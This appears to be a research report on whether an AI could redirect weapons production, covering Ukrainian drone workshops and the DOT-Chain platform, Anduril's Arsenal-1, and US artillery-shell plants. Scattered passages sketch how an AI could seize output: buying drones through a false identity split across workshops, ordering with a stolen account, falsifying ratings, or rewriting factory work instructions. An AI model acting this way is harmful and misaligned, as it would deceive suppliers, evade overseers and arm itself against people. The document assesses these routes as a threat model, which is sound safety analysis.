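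No single computer system controls Ukraine's drone production, which makes it harder for an AI to redirect. An AI that broke into one company's scheduling software could change what that company makes, but it would have to break into each of the others separately, and a basement workshop where people solder drones by hand may have no such software. Soldiers would also probably examine or replace the firmware in any drones the AI had altered, though this would be less effective against a function hidden in a chip that nobody reprograms.

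The protection that comes from having many manufacturers may shrink as the industry matures. In 2025 Zhumadilov said that three manufacturers already had products in real demand, and he expected five to seven "really big champions" to emerge. If a few firms end up making most of the drones, breaking into those firms would be enough to redirect most of the production.

A more serious weakness is that an AI might be able to buy drones without breaking in. Firms with idle capacity want customers, and Ukrainian workshops have long sold to charities and individual army units. An AI with money and a convincing false identity could split an order among 50 workshops, each of which would believe it was helping the army. It would still need people to collect and store the drones, and it would have to get explosives elsewhere. This is conjecture, but dispersal would make such a purchase easier to hide,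 since each workshop would see only its own small share.

It is also unclear whether anyone would notice the extra drones in national figures. One percent of "more than 4 million" is 40,000 drones, about what 33 workshops the size of the Kyiv basement make in a year. Imports are also hard to track. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Rustem Umerov* (2024) puts the Ukrainian-made share of drones supplied to the forces in 2024 at 96.2 percent. If that refers to the 1.2 million the ministry supplied, fewer than 50,000 were foreign. Yet customs recorded nearly 600,000 light drones from China that year. Volunteers and civilians may well have bought the rest, but the ministry's count doesn't show where those drones went.

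The variety of designs makes checking harder. The Unmanned Systems Forces, the military's drone branch, use more than 250 models, with uneven technical standards. Zhumadilov defends the variety as a source of flexibility against a larger enemy. The marine who handles firmware would prefer a few good models with common settings, to save time. Common settings would also make an altered drone easier to spot, since a technician who sees hundreds of models has no clear idea what is normal for each.

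Most purchasing is secret as well. According to OSW, public tenders accounted for 15.4 billion of the 114 billion hryvnias in drone contracts in 2024, or about 14 percent. The Accounting Chamber, Ukraine's state auditor, examined drone purchases from 2024 and some from early 2025. Its public notice, *Інформаційне повідомлення про виконання рішення Рахункової палати від 06.03.2026 № 8-1* (2026), reports that more than half of the contracts with domestic manufacturers broke procurement law and that the shortcomings came to over 77 billion hryvnias. The detailed findings are secret. Secrecy protects factories from Russian missiles, but it also keeps away journalists and competitors who might notice something odd.

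Some of the records are false. In August 2026 Ukraine's security service arrested a former brigade commander and three others over 580 FPV drones that existed only on paper. The commander had allegedly given subordinates forged delivery documents to sign, then told them to hide from inspectors that the drones did not exist and write them off as combat losses (RBC-Ukraine's *Списали 580 дронів для ЗСУ як "втрачені в бою"* (2026)). An AI with a secret stock would have the opposite problem, real drones with no paperwork. But false reports of combat losses could also hide the removal of real drones from a depot, because units lose so many that a few hundred more look normal.

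### Certification and a central record

Since December 2024, the government has tried to impose some order by requiring suppliers to have a certificate that their drones meet technical standards and an expert assessment that clears each model for military use. OSW reports that the new rules slowed purchases and created openings for corruption, because sales now depended on having the right documents. The ministry still approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026, according to UA.News. Approving a model also gives little assurance about a particular drone that a workshop builds a year later.

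DOT-Chain Defence, an online ordering platform that the procurement agency launched in July 2025, does more to restore a central record. A combat unit picks a product from a catalog, the manufacturer delivers it, and the agency handles the contract and payment. The platform began with 12 brigades and now serves more than 500 units (Mukhina (2026), *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist*). By November 2026 it had delivered more than 1.5 million drones and other items, worth over 100 billion hryvnias, from 300 manufacturers (h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026)). Items in stock arrived in eight days on average.

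The platform ties each order to a unit, a manufacturer and a payment, and the agency watches deliveries closely and often fines firms for lateness. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The military can now submit ratings and feedback on drones* (2025) announced a feature that lets soldiers rate the drones they receive from one to five and describe how they performed in combat. Units also earn points for confirmed strikes and can spend them on more equipment. *How DOT-Chain Defence is changing rules of game for Ukraine's drone industry*, on the news site Censor.NET, lists 40 points for a tank and 6 for an infantryman. A unit that received fewer drones than it paid for, or drones that behaved strangely, would have a reason to complain and a way to do so.

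However, only one in five of the drones that the agency buys goes through the platform. A previous minister wanted 70 percent of FPV drones to go through it in 2026, but his successors dropped the target, Zhumadilov explains in LB.ua's *Marketplace or tender?* (2026). The agency also has contracts for its other purchases, but drones that volunteers or foreign governments buy directly can bypass it. The State Audit Service is checking 92 defense organizations, all state enterprises or agencies, according to UNN, so the auditors see a private workshop only through its government contracts.

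A central record also gives an intruder one place to attack. No senior officer has to approve an order on DOT-Chain, which the ministry presents as an advantage in *Military receives over million drones through DOT-Chain Defence in year*, on Censor.NET. An AI with a stolen account could order drones in a brigade's name, although it would need someone to intercept the delivery. Falsifying ratings and orders might work better. Since March 2026 the General Staff has chosen drones for its central purchases only from a ranking that draws on platform orders and battlefield data, so false data could influence purchases far larger than the platform's own. The agency says it runs DOT-Chain in a closed environment, under the same security requirements as the army's battlefield and stock-keeping systems. That should make a break-in harder, but it doesn't protect against someone who already has access.

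Neither the platform nor the certificates show what a workshop makes for customers outside the system, but a record of the parts it buys might. Every FPV drone needs four motors, with magnets that were probably imported, so a firm that bought parts for 10,000 drones and delivered 7,000 would have to account for the difference. Ukraine does not yet keep such a record. Zhumadilov told LB.ua that it would have to monitor "who is importing what and from where" sooner or later, but for now its manufacturers buy whatever works from all over the world.

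## How automated is Anduril's Arsenal-1?

Arsenal-1 had almost no automation when it began building combat drones in March 2026. The plant, near Columbus, Ohio, belongs to Anduril, a California company that makes autonomous weapons. About 30 people started the work by hand, and by October the plant employed more than 300. If Anduril's software works as advertised, the company can change what the plant builds much faster than a traditional arms maker could, but it still needs workers to build it.

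### The plan and the factory floor

Anduril (2025) announced Arsenal-1 in January 2025 as its first "hyperscale" plant. At full size it would cover 5 million square feet and make tens of thousands of military systems a year. A software platform called Arsenal OS would link design to production. Anduril would spend nearly $1 billion of its own money and create 4,000 direct jobs. The company called its approach software-defined and did not promise an unstaffed factory. The trade press sometimes makes stronger claims about automation. American Machinist's *Anduril’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026) describes Anduril's next big plant, a Maryland shipyard, as "highly automated", although the company expects about 3,100 people to work there.

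The planned workforce for Arsenal-1 grew before construction started. In the *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* (2024), Anduril's chief strategy officer told a House committee that the plant would employ more than 1,500 people. Six weeks later the plan was for 4,000, with the same floor area and the same output of tens of thousands of systems. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 a year and each employee works 160 hours a month, the first plan comes to about 140 hours of labor per system and the second to about 380. The second is within the 270 to 530 hours that a strike drone probably takes at Alabuga, but the comparison is loose because Anduril's systems range from small sensors to jet aircraft.

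Subsidies may explain part of the increase. Anduril committed to create 4,008 jobs and secured $310 million in grants from JobsOhio, the state's development corporation (Donaldson 2026, *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone*). A state tax credit for job creation could be worth another $450 million or more. A company seeking these subsidies has a reason to promise many jobs, so 4,000 may overstate the number of workers the plant would need.

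Anduril's plans and its actual headcounts are easy to confuse:

| Date | People | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | more than 1,500 | planned workforce at full production |
| January 2025 | 4,000 | planned direct jobs |
| March 2026 | about 30 | workers starting Fury production |
| July 2026 | about 140 | workers at Arsenal-1 |
| October 2026 | more than 300 | employees at Arsenal-1 |

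Reporters toured the plant on March 19, 2026, just before production began. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) describes a large, mostly empty building with 22 workstations and a few cubicles. John Malone, who runs production of Anduril's autonomous aircraft, told the reporters, "We are definitely automation-free to start here." Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* says the floor looked more like an Ikea than a typical factory. Anduril chose what to show on the tour, but a company that sells advanced manufacturing has little apparent reason to hide its robots.

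### How workers build a Fury

The plant's first product is the YFQ-44A Fury, a jet-powered drone that flies alongside crewed fighters. It is one of two designs in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, and General Atomics makes the other.

Each of the 22 stations has about the same amount of work, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026). At the first four, workers assemble the aircraft's structure. They then install the hydraulics, fuel lines and onboard electronics, which cause most of the quality problems. At station 12 they fit the landing gear, then the wings and the engine. The last three stations are only for testing. Until the aircraft can stand on its own wheels, it sits on a custom cart, which Anduril has redesigned twice after feedback from technicians.

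With one shift, an aircraft moves to the next station every five working days, so it would spend 110 working days, or about five months, on the line. A full line would finish one aircraft a week, which matches Anduril's first goal of about 50 a year.

In the longer term, Anduril plans to build 150 aircraft a year by running three shifts a day. Three times as many people would use the same stations, so the labor per aircraft would stay about the same. Malone said an aircraft would then spend only a day and six hours at each station. If he meant 30 hours of round-the-clock work, the line could finish 200 aircraft in 250 working days, so the target of 150 seems to leave some room for delays.

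Anduril began production on March 23. *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the first finished aircraft came off the line on July 27. That was 90 weekdays later, somewhat faster than the single-shift plan. The crew may have worked extra hours or started with some parts already assembled. They also had practice from roughly six months of building early Furies in California, according to *Anduril and DRA announce multi-year deal to deploy AI-native manufacturing software* (TBPN Digest, 2026), a summary of an interview with Anduril's chief operating officer, Matt Grimm. One aircraft in 18 weeks is a good start, but it doesn't show that the plant can finish one every week.

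Nobody outside Anduril can say how many hours of labor go into a Fury. If the 30 people who launched the line could build 50 aircraft a year, each aircraft would take about 1,150 hours. The real number is probably higher, since 30 people would be barely more than one per station on a full line. If building 50 a year took all 140 people who worked at the plant in July, each aircraft would take about 5,400 hours, but some of those people were presumably managers or preparing to make other products.

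These estimates exclude the parts. A Fury has about 5,000 entries on its parts list, and Anduril says that 94 percent of the components are commercially available. If that percentage refers to entries on the list, only about 300 are specific to military aircraft. The engine is a business-jet engine. An Anduril executive told Defense One that the company can buy engines, avionics and landing gear from several vendors, so it could build hundreds of aircraft without depending on one or two suppliers. Using commercial parts makes it easier to increase production, but much of the labor in a Fury then takes place in other companies' factories.

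Explosives and propellants come from elsewhere too. Brose told Congress that Arsenal-1 would make weapons "minus the energetics", because those need special handling. An AI that secretly obtained extra Furies from the plant would not get missiles for them to fire.

Anduril does try to save labor, mainly by simplifying the product. Its designers avoid castings and forgings, which are hard to make. Brose said they had also chosen ordinary mechanical fasteners over complicated bonding, so that workers could assemble the aircraft like store-bought furniture. When workers kept having trouble with one remaining adhesive, the company decided to stop using it. "The best part is, no part," Malone told Breaking Defense. Each of these choices could reduce labor hours without adding robots.

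### What "software-defined" means here

Bright Machines sells manufacturing robots and software. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Anduril Takes Software-Defined Approach to Hyperscale Defense Manufacturing*, the company contrasts software-defined manufacturing with the older method, in which engineers set up each machine for one repetitive task. Arsenal-1 uses its software mainly to coordinate people, whereas a software-defined plant of the kind Bright Machines describes would use it mainly to control machines.

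Arsenal OS is meant to hold the data that everyone works from, so an engineer who changes a part's design should not have to send separate corrections to the buyer who orders the part and the technician who installs it. Anduril plans for it to cover simulation, drawings, parts lists, purchasing, work orders and testing, so it would also do the job of a manufacturing execution system. In *Anduril looks to commercial industry as it aims to scale*, Cushman describes it as a company-owned interface that brings together different programs.

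The technician learns about the change from a digital work instruction, a step-by-step guide to the parts, tools and order of assembly. Anduril has about 30 core products in hundreds of variants, according to TBPN Digest. If an Australian customer needs a different radio bracket from an American customer, somebody has to rewrite the instructions. When people did this by hand, they issued the changes in batches once or twice a year, so the production lines often worked from outdated information.

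In a deal announced in January 2026, Anduril chose software from Dirac, a New York company, to write these instructions from the design. D2P Magazine reports Dirac's claim that the average writing time fell from 12 hours to 90 minutes. Dirac calls this a roughly tenfold speedup, but it is eightfold. More than 100 Anduril engineers had been spending about half their time on instructions. If the same improvement applied to all that work, it would save around 1,750 hours a week, equal to about 44 full-time engineers. These numbers come from the seller and from early trials. The software would save engineers' time, but a technician would still have to install the bracket.

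The building has few fixed installations, which Anduril calls "monuments". It has no giant cranes or permanent test rigs, and workers can move everything on the Fury line. Power and other utilities come from overhead. Grimm told reporters that the company could double the line, shrink it or move it to make room for another product.

Anduril wants to move workers just as easily. Malone described the goal as a "fungible space and fungible workforce". The first technicians follow each aircraft through all 22 stations and learn to build the whole thing. Later recruits will specialize, eventually in a single station, and will need to know only two and a half days' worth of work. The same division of labor sped up FPV production at Vyrii. It should also make it easier to switch people to a different product, since each person has little to relearn.

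To change products, Anduril would load a new design and new instructions, order different parts, rearrange the carts and reassign the staff. The company hopes to do this routinely. The method works because people are adaptable. Someone who installed a wing last week can attach a missile fin this week if the instructions are clear, whereas a robot might need a new gripper, new programming and testing. Replacing the workers with current robots would probably make the plant less flexible.

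An AI that controlled Arsenal OS might be able to change the instructions that hundreds of people follow, much as Agent-5 directs factory workers in *AI 2027*. The workers might not find a new product strange, because the plant is designed to switch between products. The AI would still have to get the change past the people who approve orders and inspect the output.

### Is the reason for delaying automation a good one?

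Malone gave two reasons for starting without robots. The first was that fixed machinery, such as "a massive robot that installs the wings", would be very hard to change later. The second came from his time at Tesla, where Elon Musk tried to automate everything on the Model 3 line. Malone said this threatened the increase in production, and that Tesla ended up building cars in a tent in the parking lot.

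The timing gives the first argument some support. Fortune's *Palmer Luckey’s defense company, which thrived during Trump’s first term* (2025), an Associated Press report, gave July 2026 as the planned start of production. Anduril started in March and had a finished aircraft in July. In the process, it changed the cart and stopped using the adhesive, and changes like these would have cost more if it had already built robots around the old process. But we can't tell how long an automated line would have taken, so the early start is only weak evidence.

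The low volume of production is a better argument for using technicians instead of robots, though Malone didn't make it. If the factory ran one shift a day, a robot that installed wings would be used once every five working days. It would be idle for most of the year, while a technician could do other work between installations.

As far as its public plans show, the Air Force has not yet ordered enough aircraft to change this. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that Anduril and General Atomics received production contracts in June, months early, because both aircraft already met the requirements. The Air Force didn't disclose how many it had ordered. The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen* quotes the Air Force secretary on a plan to buy more than 150 from the two companies combined by the end of the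 decade. If Anduril got half of a 150-aircraft order, it would build about 20 a year, well below what one shift could do. In June, before its line had finished any aircraft, Anduril said the line could already deliver up to 150 a year.

Demand may grow later. Soha's *Cột mốc lịch sử khi Mỹ bắt đầu vận hành độc lập*, a Vietnamese news report, says the Air Force received its first FQ-44A in August and expects to have about 500 aircraft of both types by 2032. To supply its share, Anduril would need to build perhaps 60 to 90 a year after 2029, which it could do by adding a second shift.

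Tesla is a less convincing example than Malone made it sound. Brose had used Tesla as a model for Arsenal in 2024. He told Congress that the company made dozens of engineering changes a week to its Model S production lines while expanding output, and that a single Tesla factory made four to five thousand cars a week. Tesla's plants contain many robots, so automation evidently doesn't prevent frequent changes. Both accounts can be true if Tesla learned to automate the steps that had stopped changing and left the rest to people. Tesla's experience would then be a reason to wait before automating, but it wouldn't show that people will always have to do the work.

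Malone seems to agree. He said early production usually shows which steps a company should automate. For the Fury, he mentioned painting, building subassemblies, handling materials and moving aircraft between stations. Apart from the subassemblies, automating these steps would leave most of the installation work at the 22 stations to people.

The delay may have other causes that Anduril has less reason to mention. In March it had no production contract, so buying robots for the Fury line would have been risky. It had also promised Ohio thousands of jobs, which gives it some incentive not to automate them.

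### Where more automation could come from

In March, Anduril expected to have 250 people at Arsenal-1 by the end of the year, but J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026) reports that the plant had already passed 300 by October 19 and that hiring will continue. Not all of them build Furies, since Anduril planned to start three more lines there by the end of 2026, for the Roadrunner (a drone that takes off and lands vertically), the Barracuda cruise missile and a classified product.

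The Barracuda is the most likely of the known products to justify robots. Anduril has signed a framework agreement with the Pentagon that could lead to thousands of Barracuda-500 missiles a year for seven years, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Air-launched Barracuda-500 munitions to be produced for U.S. military*. Even 2,000 a year would require a single shift to finish one every working hour. A robot on that line would repeat its task all day, so low volume would no longer be a reason to avoid robots. If Anduril still builds the missiles mostly by hand at that rate, it will be because people are cheaper or more flexible than the robots it can buy.

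Anduril's plans for the Maryland shipyard, Arsenal-2, suggest that it expects to need many people even in a plant that won't open until 2030. The yard will make parts for nuclear submarines and have 3,100 workers. Arsenal OS will connect its production, movement of materials, inspections and paperwork, according to MarineLink's *US Navy, Anduril Unveil $6.6B Shipyard Plan for Submarine Parts Production*. Portal Obronny's *Anduril wchodzi do programu Virginia* (2026), a Polish report, says that digital instructions should help new welders, pipefitters, electricians and inspectors start work sooner. It also quotes an official's estimate that the yard will add about 9 million hours of labor a year. That would be 2,900 hours per worker, far more than a normal working year. The official may have included suppliers' hours, or may have counted the hours that older shipyards would need for the same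 work. In the second case, Anduril would be expected to save about a third of those hours.

Parts suppliers may be able to automate sooner than Arsenal-1. Hadrian, another California company, machines metal parts for defense and space firms and makes automation its main selling point. Computer-controlled tools already do the cutting in this kind of work, so the remaining labor is mostly programming, loading and inspection. Even so, Hadrian said in July 2025 that a new 270,000-square-foot factory in Mesa, Arizona, would create 350 jobs, which is a large staff for a company that sells automation. This works out to 1.3 jobs per thousand square feet, compared with 0.8 in the full plan for Arsenal-1, but the comparison doesn't show that Hadrian is less automated, because aircraft take up far more room than machined parts. If suppliers like Hadrian cut their labor, the total labor needed to build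 a Fury could fall even while Anduril's own technicians still assemble it by hand.

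## What has automation changed in American artillery shell production?

Robots do some of the hottest and heaviest work in American shell production, but automation has not brought the large increase in output that the Army planned. A new plant in Mesquite, Texas, which the Army promoted for its "high levels of automation", had not made any usable parts by March 2026, almost two years after it opened. Three existing plants made all the shell bodies. The best known, in Scranton, Pennsylvania, uses robots alongside a few hundred workers.

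Robots ought to be better suited to making shells than to making Anduril's Fury, because plants make the same shell design in large numbers. The 155 mm shell, the Army's standard artillery round, is a steel body about 33 inches long filled with explosive. The Army wants 100,000 of them a month. General Dynamics, which runs the Scranton and Mesquite plants, has made the bodies for 20 years.

### From steel bar to finished round

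Steel reaches Scranton by rail. *Central Billet Yard at Scranton Army Ammunition Plant* (Boothby, 2024) describes how a worker unloads it with a remotely operated crane. The bars are 20 feet long and weigh about 2,000 pounds, according to WVIA News (2023), and the plant checks the steel's chemistry in a sample from each one. A machine then cuts each bar into 14-inch, 115-pound billets, enough for about 17 shells.

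The next steps are the most automated. A large robot in heat-resistant casing lifts the billets into a furnace, which heats them to 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit in about an hour and a quarter, according to video captions on DVIDS, the US military's media service. The billets then go through three presses. The first pierces the billet, the second extrudes it and the third draws it out to about 30 inches, according to *Press Process at Scranton Army Ammunition Plant* (Boothby, 2024). A robot also moves the steel from one forging step to the next. The plant was already using a robot before most of its modernization. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported one working at the furnace "all day long" in April 2023.

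The plant checks each tube's dimensions while the metal is still at nearly 1,700 degrees. After the tubes cool, a worker stacks them with a forklift. Lathes and grinders shape the metal, and conveyors carry it between machines. To form the nose, a machine reheats the tip to 1,500 degrees in 15 seconds and a press squeezes it inward. A seam, wrinkle or crack at this point is a reason to reject the shell (Whipple, 2024, *Nosing Process at Scranton Army Ammunition Plant*). Another machine cuts a thread inside the nose to hold the fuze, the device that sets off the explosive.

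The shells then go through heat treatment, an oil bath and ultrasonic inspection. Workers measure them several times, with tools that reminded the AFP reporter in SpaceWar of museum pieces, then paint them and give them batch numbers.

The Scranton plant ships the empty shell bodies to a plant in Iowa, where workers melt explosive and pour it into them. They also add a small supplementary charge and a lifting plug. The Army accepts the shells into its inventory after batch testing. For safety, soldiers fit the fuze in the field.

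People at Scranton therefore mostly move material between the automated steps, inspect the shells and keep the machines running. Particle.news' *Pennsylvania Ammunition Plant Increases Production for Ukraine* puts the workforce at about 300. Particle.news is an aggregator and a weak source, but the figure fits TIME's account of hundreds of people working around the clock. At the plant's March 2026 rate of 15,000 bodies a month, 300 people would make 50 each. If each person works 160 hours a month, that is 3.2 hours of labor per body. This excludes the labor of making the steel, the explosive and everything else the gun crew needs.

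ABC News' *Pennsylvania ammo plant boosts production of key artillery shell* reports that the 36,000 shells a month Particle.news credits to Scranton include output from plants in nearby Wilkes-Barre. Scranton therefore makes fewer than the 120 shells per worker a month that this total would imply. To work out how much labor the robots have saved, we would need a headcount from before they were installed.

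### Missed deadlines

American plants made about 14,000 rounds a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By September 2025 the Army had spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production, according to Vandiver (2026). The Department of War Office of Inspector General found that output was 36,000 rounds a month in March 2026 (*Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition*, 2026). An Army representative confirmed that the rate was the same in July, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*.

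Output may even have fallen. *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that the Army said it was making 40,000 shells a month in 2024 and gave the same figure a year later. The Army and the inspectors may also have counted shells differently.

The department's official deadline for 100,000 a month was October 2025. In 2024 the Army expected to get there by December 2025, and in July 2025 it moved the date to the spring of 2026. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the inspectors' figures for each plant that makes shell bodies:

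| Plant | Planned bodies per month | Made per month, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The two Pennsylvania sites together made 36,000 shell bodies a month, the same number ABC News reported in August 2024. Their output had not risen in 19 months, while Scranton was undergoing a $400 million modernization. The inspectors blamed Scranton's shortfall on problems upgrading its equipment.

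Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026) reports that the inspectors called the metal bodies "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 rounds. They are probably right about the target, but a shortage of bodies doesn't fully explain the current rate, because the plants made about 10,000 more bodies a month than the Army got finished rounds. Some of the extra bodies may have gone into stock or to other customers. The filling plants may also have been unable to keep up, since the Army missed its goal for filling and packing too.

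Filling capacity is now growing faster than the supply of shell bodies. General Dynamics has opened a plant in Camden, Arkansas, with two lines that fill, assemble and pack shells. The U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* puts the plant's output at 50,000 shells a month when fully operational, and mentions advanced automation and digital quality tracking. Another plant, in Parsons, Kansas, opened in April 2026 and should eventually fill 12,000 a month. The Army paid $36 million to set it up (Chambers, 2026, *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble*). The Army has also awarded a $635 million contract for a new artillery complex in Iowa (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*).

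With these additions, the Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) interprets this to mean that the Army expects to pass its target by then. However, if Mesquite still produces nothing, the other plants will supply at most 71,000 shell bodies a month, and about half of the filling capacity will go unused.

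The Army now plans to get 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from suppliers that it expects to have ready by December 2028. Together with the 71,000, that would bring the total to exactly 100,000, more than three years late. The plan also assumes that Scranton will more than double its output.

### What went wrong at Mesquite

General Dynamics offered to adapt existing machines to make the M107, a shell that dates from 1958, instead of ordering new machines for the M795, the current standard shell, which is slightly longer and heavier. Army officials thought this would be faster and accepted the risk, although nobody had shown that the equipment could meet American specifications. In November 2022 they added the work to General Dynamics' Scranton contract without inviting competing bids.

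The plant opened in May 2024 with machinery from Repkon, a Turkish company. The Army said its lines could switch between calibers from 60 mm to 155 mm "with minimal changeover requirements". The inspectors put the cost at $469 million. ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory* cites a later Army figure of $533 million.

ProPublica interviewed 36 current and former employees of General Dynamics and the government, and reviewed company documents, photographs and videos. According to former workers, oil-soaked robots regularly caught fire as they moved steel heated to 1,800 degrees. One fire melted a robot's cables and disabled it for a week. Other robot arms swung out of control and hit calibrated equipment, or dropped blocks of steel on the floor. The machine that was supposed to stretch the steel often cracked it. Workers took turns hitting the presses with sledgehammers to make them work, but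 the presses still misshaped nearly every shell.

General Dynamics says the article "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances", but its spokesman did not answer when ProPublica asked him to identify the errors. The company told the inspectors that it had met or exceeded requirements.

The Army's dispute with General Dynamics began long before the opening ceremony. The company missed its first milestones within seven months of getting the contract, and in June 2023 the Army sent it a formal letter about the schedule. By mid-2025 the Army was considering taking the project away from the company, partly because the equipment did not meet the contract's technical requirements. In August it ordered the company to stop work on two of the three lines, and it later extended the order through April 2026. Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, told lawmakers in February 2026 that he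 was "not happy". The plant was still not close to making parts, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Mesquite Facility Not Close To Making 155mm Metal Parts*.

The Army and General Dynamics have since agreed that the company will finish two lines instead of three, mainly to supply foreign buyers. The Army does not plan to put in more money. Altman cites a Bloomberg report that General Dynamics will spend $200 million and replace Repkon's machines with equipment from Deterrence Defense, a California firm whose technology ProPublica calls "little-proven". The Army told ProPublica that it would recover some of its money through discounts on future orders. The inspectors were not persuaded by the new target of 20,000 a month, because the Army had not explained how the plant would reach it.

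Mesquite's failure is weak evidence that robots can't make shells. The plant failed at least partly because its managers chose unproven machines designed for a different shell and rushed to install them, and Scranton's robot has handled hot steel for years. Mesquite does support Anduril's argument that fixed machinery is hard to change, because its machines could not handle even the differences between two shells of the same caliber.

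It also shows why a plant's planned labor savings can be misleading. If Mesquite had made its planned 30,000 bodies a month with fewer than 600 people, it would have beaten Scranton's output per worker. But it has no usable output, so its usable output per worker is zero. A fair comparison needs a headcount and several months of steady production from a working new line.

### The parts that come from elsewhere

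If Mesquite had worked as planned, the Army would still have needed far more explosive, propellant and fuzes. Army slides from 2024, published by the defense industry association NDIA, list suppliers in eight countries for a complete 155 mm round.

The three approved sources of TNT for filling the shells are in Poland, Australia and India. The slides also list an alternative explosive that BAE Systems makes in Tennessee. Other companies make the fuzes and the primers that ignite the propellant.

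Much of this supply chain is for propellant, which gunners load behind the shell in modules. The Army plans on four modules per shell, so the target of 100,000 shells a month would require 400,000 modules a month. The U.S. Army's *US Army awards key contracts to further enhance 155mm artillery production capacity* announces contracts for 2.2 million modules and 500,000 bagged charges, each equivalent to four modules. Together, these would supply about 1.05 million shells, or ten and a half months of production at the target rate.

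The supply of propellant chemicals may be harder to increase than the supply of modules. *New Army report details foreign reliance in energetics supply chain* (Minadeo, 2025) covers a September 2025 Army report that identifies two essential ingredients the United States does not make. One is nitroguanidine, which the Army buys from a single German company. A chemical used to make it may become more expensive or unavailable as other demand for that chemical in Germany falls. The other is a high grade of nitrocellulose. The Army is adding a facility to make it at its Radford plant in Virginia, but doesn't expect full capability until late 2030. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, suspects that some raw materials for American propellants still come from China.

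The inspectors mostly blamed metal parts, and these delays do not show that explosives or propellant have held back shell production so far. But explosives and propellant would probably become the next limit if the metal plants recovered. *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements. Without such a plan, the Army could easily spend money on one part of the supply chain while another holds up production.

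Shells are also a poor target for redirection because the work is divided among so many plants. If an AI secretly had Scranton make extra shell bodies, it would have only steel tubes. It would need several other companies to supply the explosive, propellant, primers and fuzes, and it would also need howitzers and someone to load them.

### Where the labor goes

The forging robot at Scranton replaces people who would otherwise handle red-hot steel, but people still repair the robot, inspect the shells and move them to the next machine. *People and progress*, a U.S. Army article about modernizing its ammunition plants, says that technology alone is not enough and that automation is meant to redefine people's roles. The Army has a reason to reassure its workers, but what has happened at its plants fits the claim.

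New machines need even more human help before they run reliably. Someone has to install them, find out why the parts come out wrong, adjust the machines and try again. Mesquite's staff did this for two years without success, and Scranton's upgrades have also been slow. When a company reports how few people will run a finished line, it leaves out this work and the work of the firms that build and service the machines.

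A capable AI could take over some of this work. In 2022, it might have compared the M107 equipment with the M795 specifications and advised the Army not to buy the equipment. It could also work out from sensor data why a press was misshaping shells. But until robots can do general repair work, a person would have to replace the melted cables and clear the dropped steel off the floor.

This need for people is likely to be greatest when industry is expanding quickly, because more of the machines are new. The experience at Mesquite suggests that many of the human workers in the factory zones of *AI 2027* would be there to get machines working. The need should fall once companies are installing copies of a proven design, because engineers can apply what they learned on the first line to the second. Mesquite has not reached that stage, and General Dynamics is about to start again there with a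 different supplier's machines.

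## How close do dark factories, and China's weapons plants, come to running without people?

Some factories run machines or whole lines unattended for hours, and the Japanese robot maker FANUC reportedly runs one plant unattended for weeks, but no well-documented factory operates without staff. The most detailed public claims about an automated Chinese weapons plant concern a factory in Chengdu that makes parts for the J-20 stealth fighter. Its machines reportedly run more than 21 hours a day with far fewer workers than before, but people still do the final assembly by hand.

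### Four meanings of "dark factory"

In a dark factory in the strict sense, human hands never touch the product at any stage, according to Assembly, a trade magazine. Companies and reporters often use the term more loosely. They may mean that one machine runs overnight, that nobody is on the floor for one shift, that one line needs no operators, or that the whole plant has no staff. Machining centers, which cut metal parts under computer control, can already run all night. AMT's *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from an American trade association, describes lights-out processes as a more realistic goal for most manufacturers than entire lights-out plants.

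Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| One machine runs overnight | Hours from the last person's departure to the first stop |
| One shift runs unattended | Hours with nobody on the floor, plus any help from a control room and the labor of preparing the shift |
| One line runs unattended | Human interventions per thousand units, and the range of products the line can make |
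| A whole plant has no staff | A payroll that includes maintenance workers and contractors, and the number of days until output stops |

The number of interventions per thousand units may be the most useful of these measures, because it shows how long a line could run without help. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026) that an "unmanned" line at the electronics company TCL finishes an air conditioner every seven seconds. If that line needed one intervention per thousand units, somebody would have to step in about every two hours. At the same intervention rate, a line that made one drone every three minutes, the pace Vyrii claims in Ukraine, could run for 50 hours.

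High reliability is hard to reach because each product goes through many steps. If there are 100 steps and each works 99.99 percent of the time, about one unit in a hundred still runs into a fault. The air conditioner line would then need help every 12 minutes. Engineers can reduce the problem by having robots set a faulty unit aside and carry on, but if a worn part caused the fault, the fault will recur until someone replaces the part.

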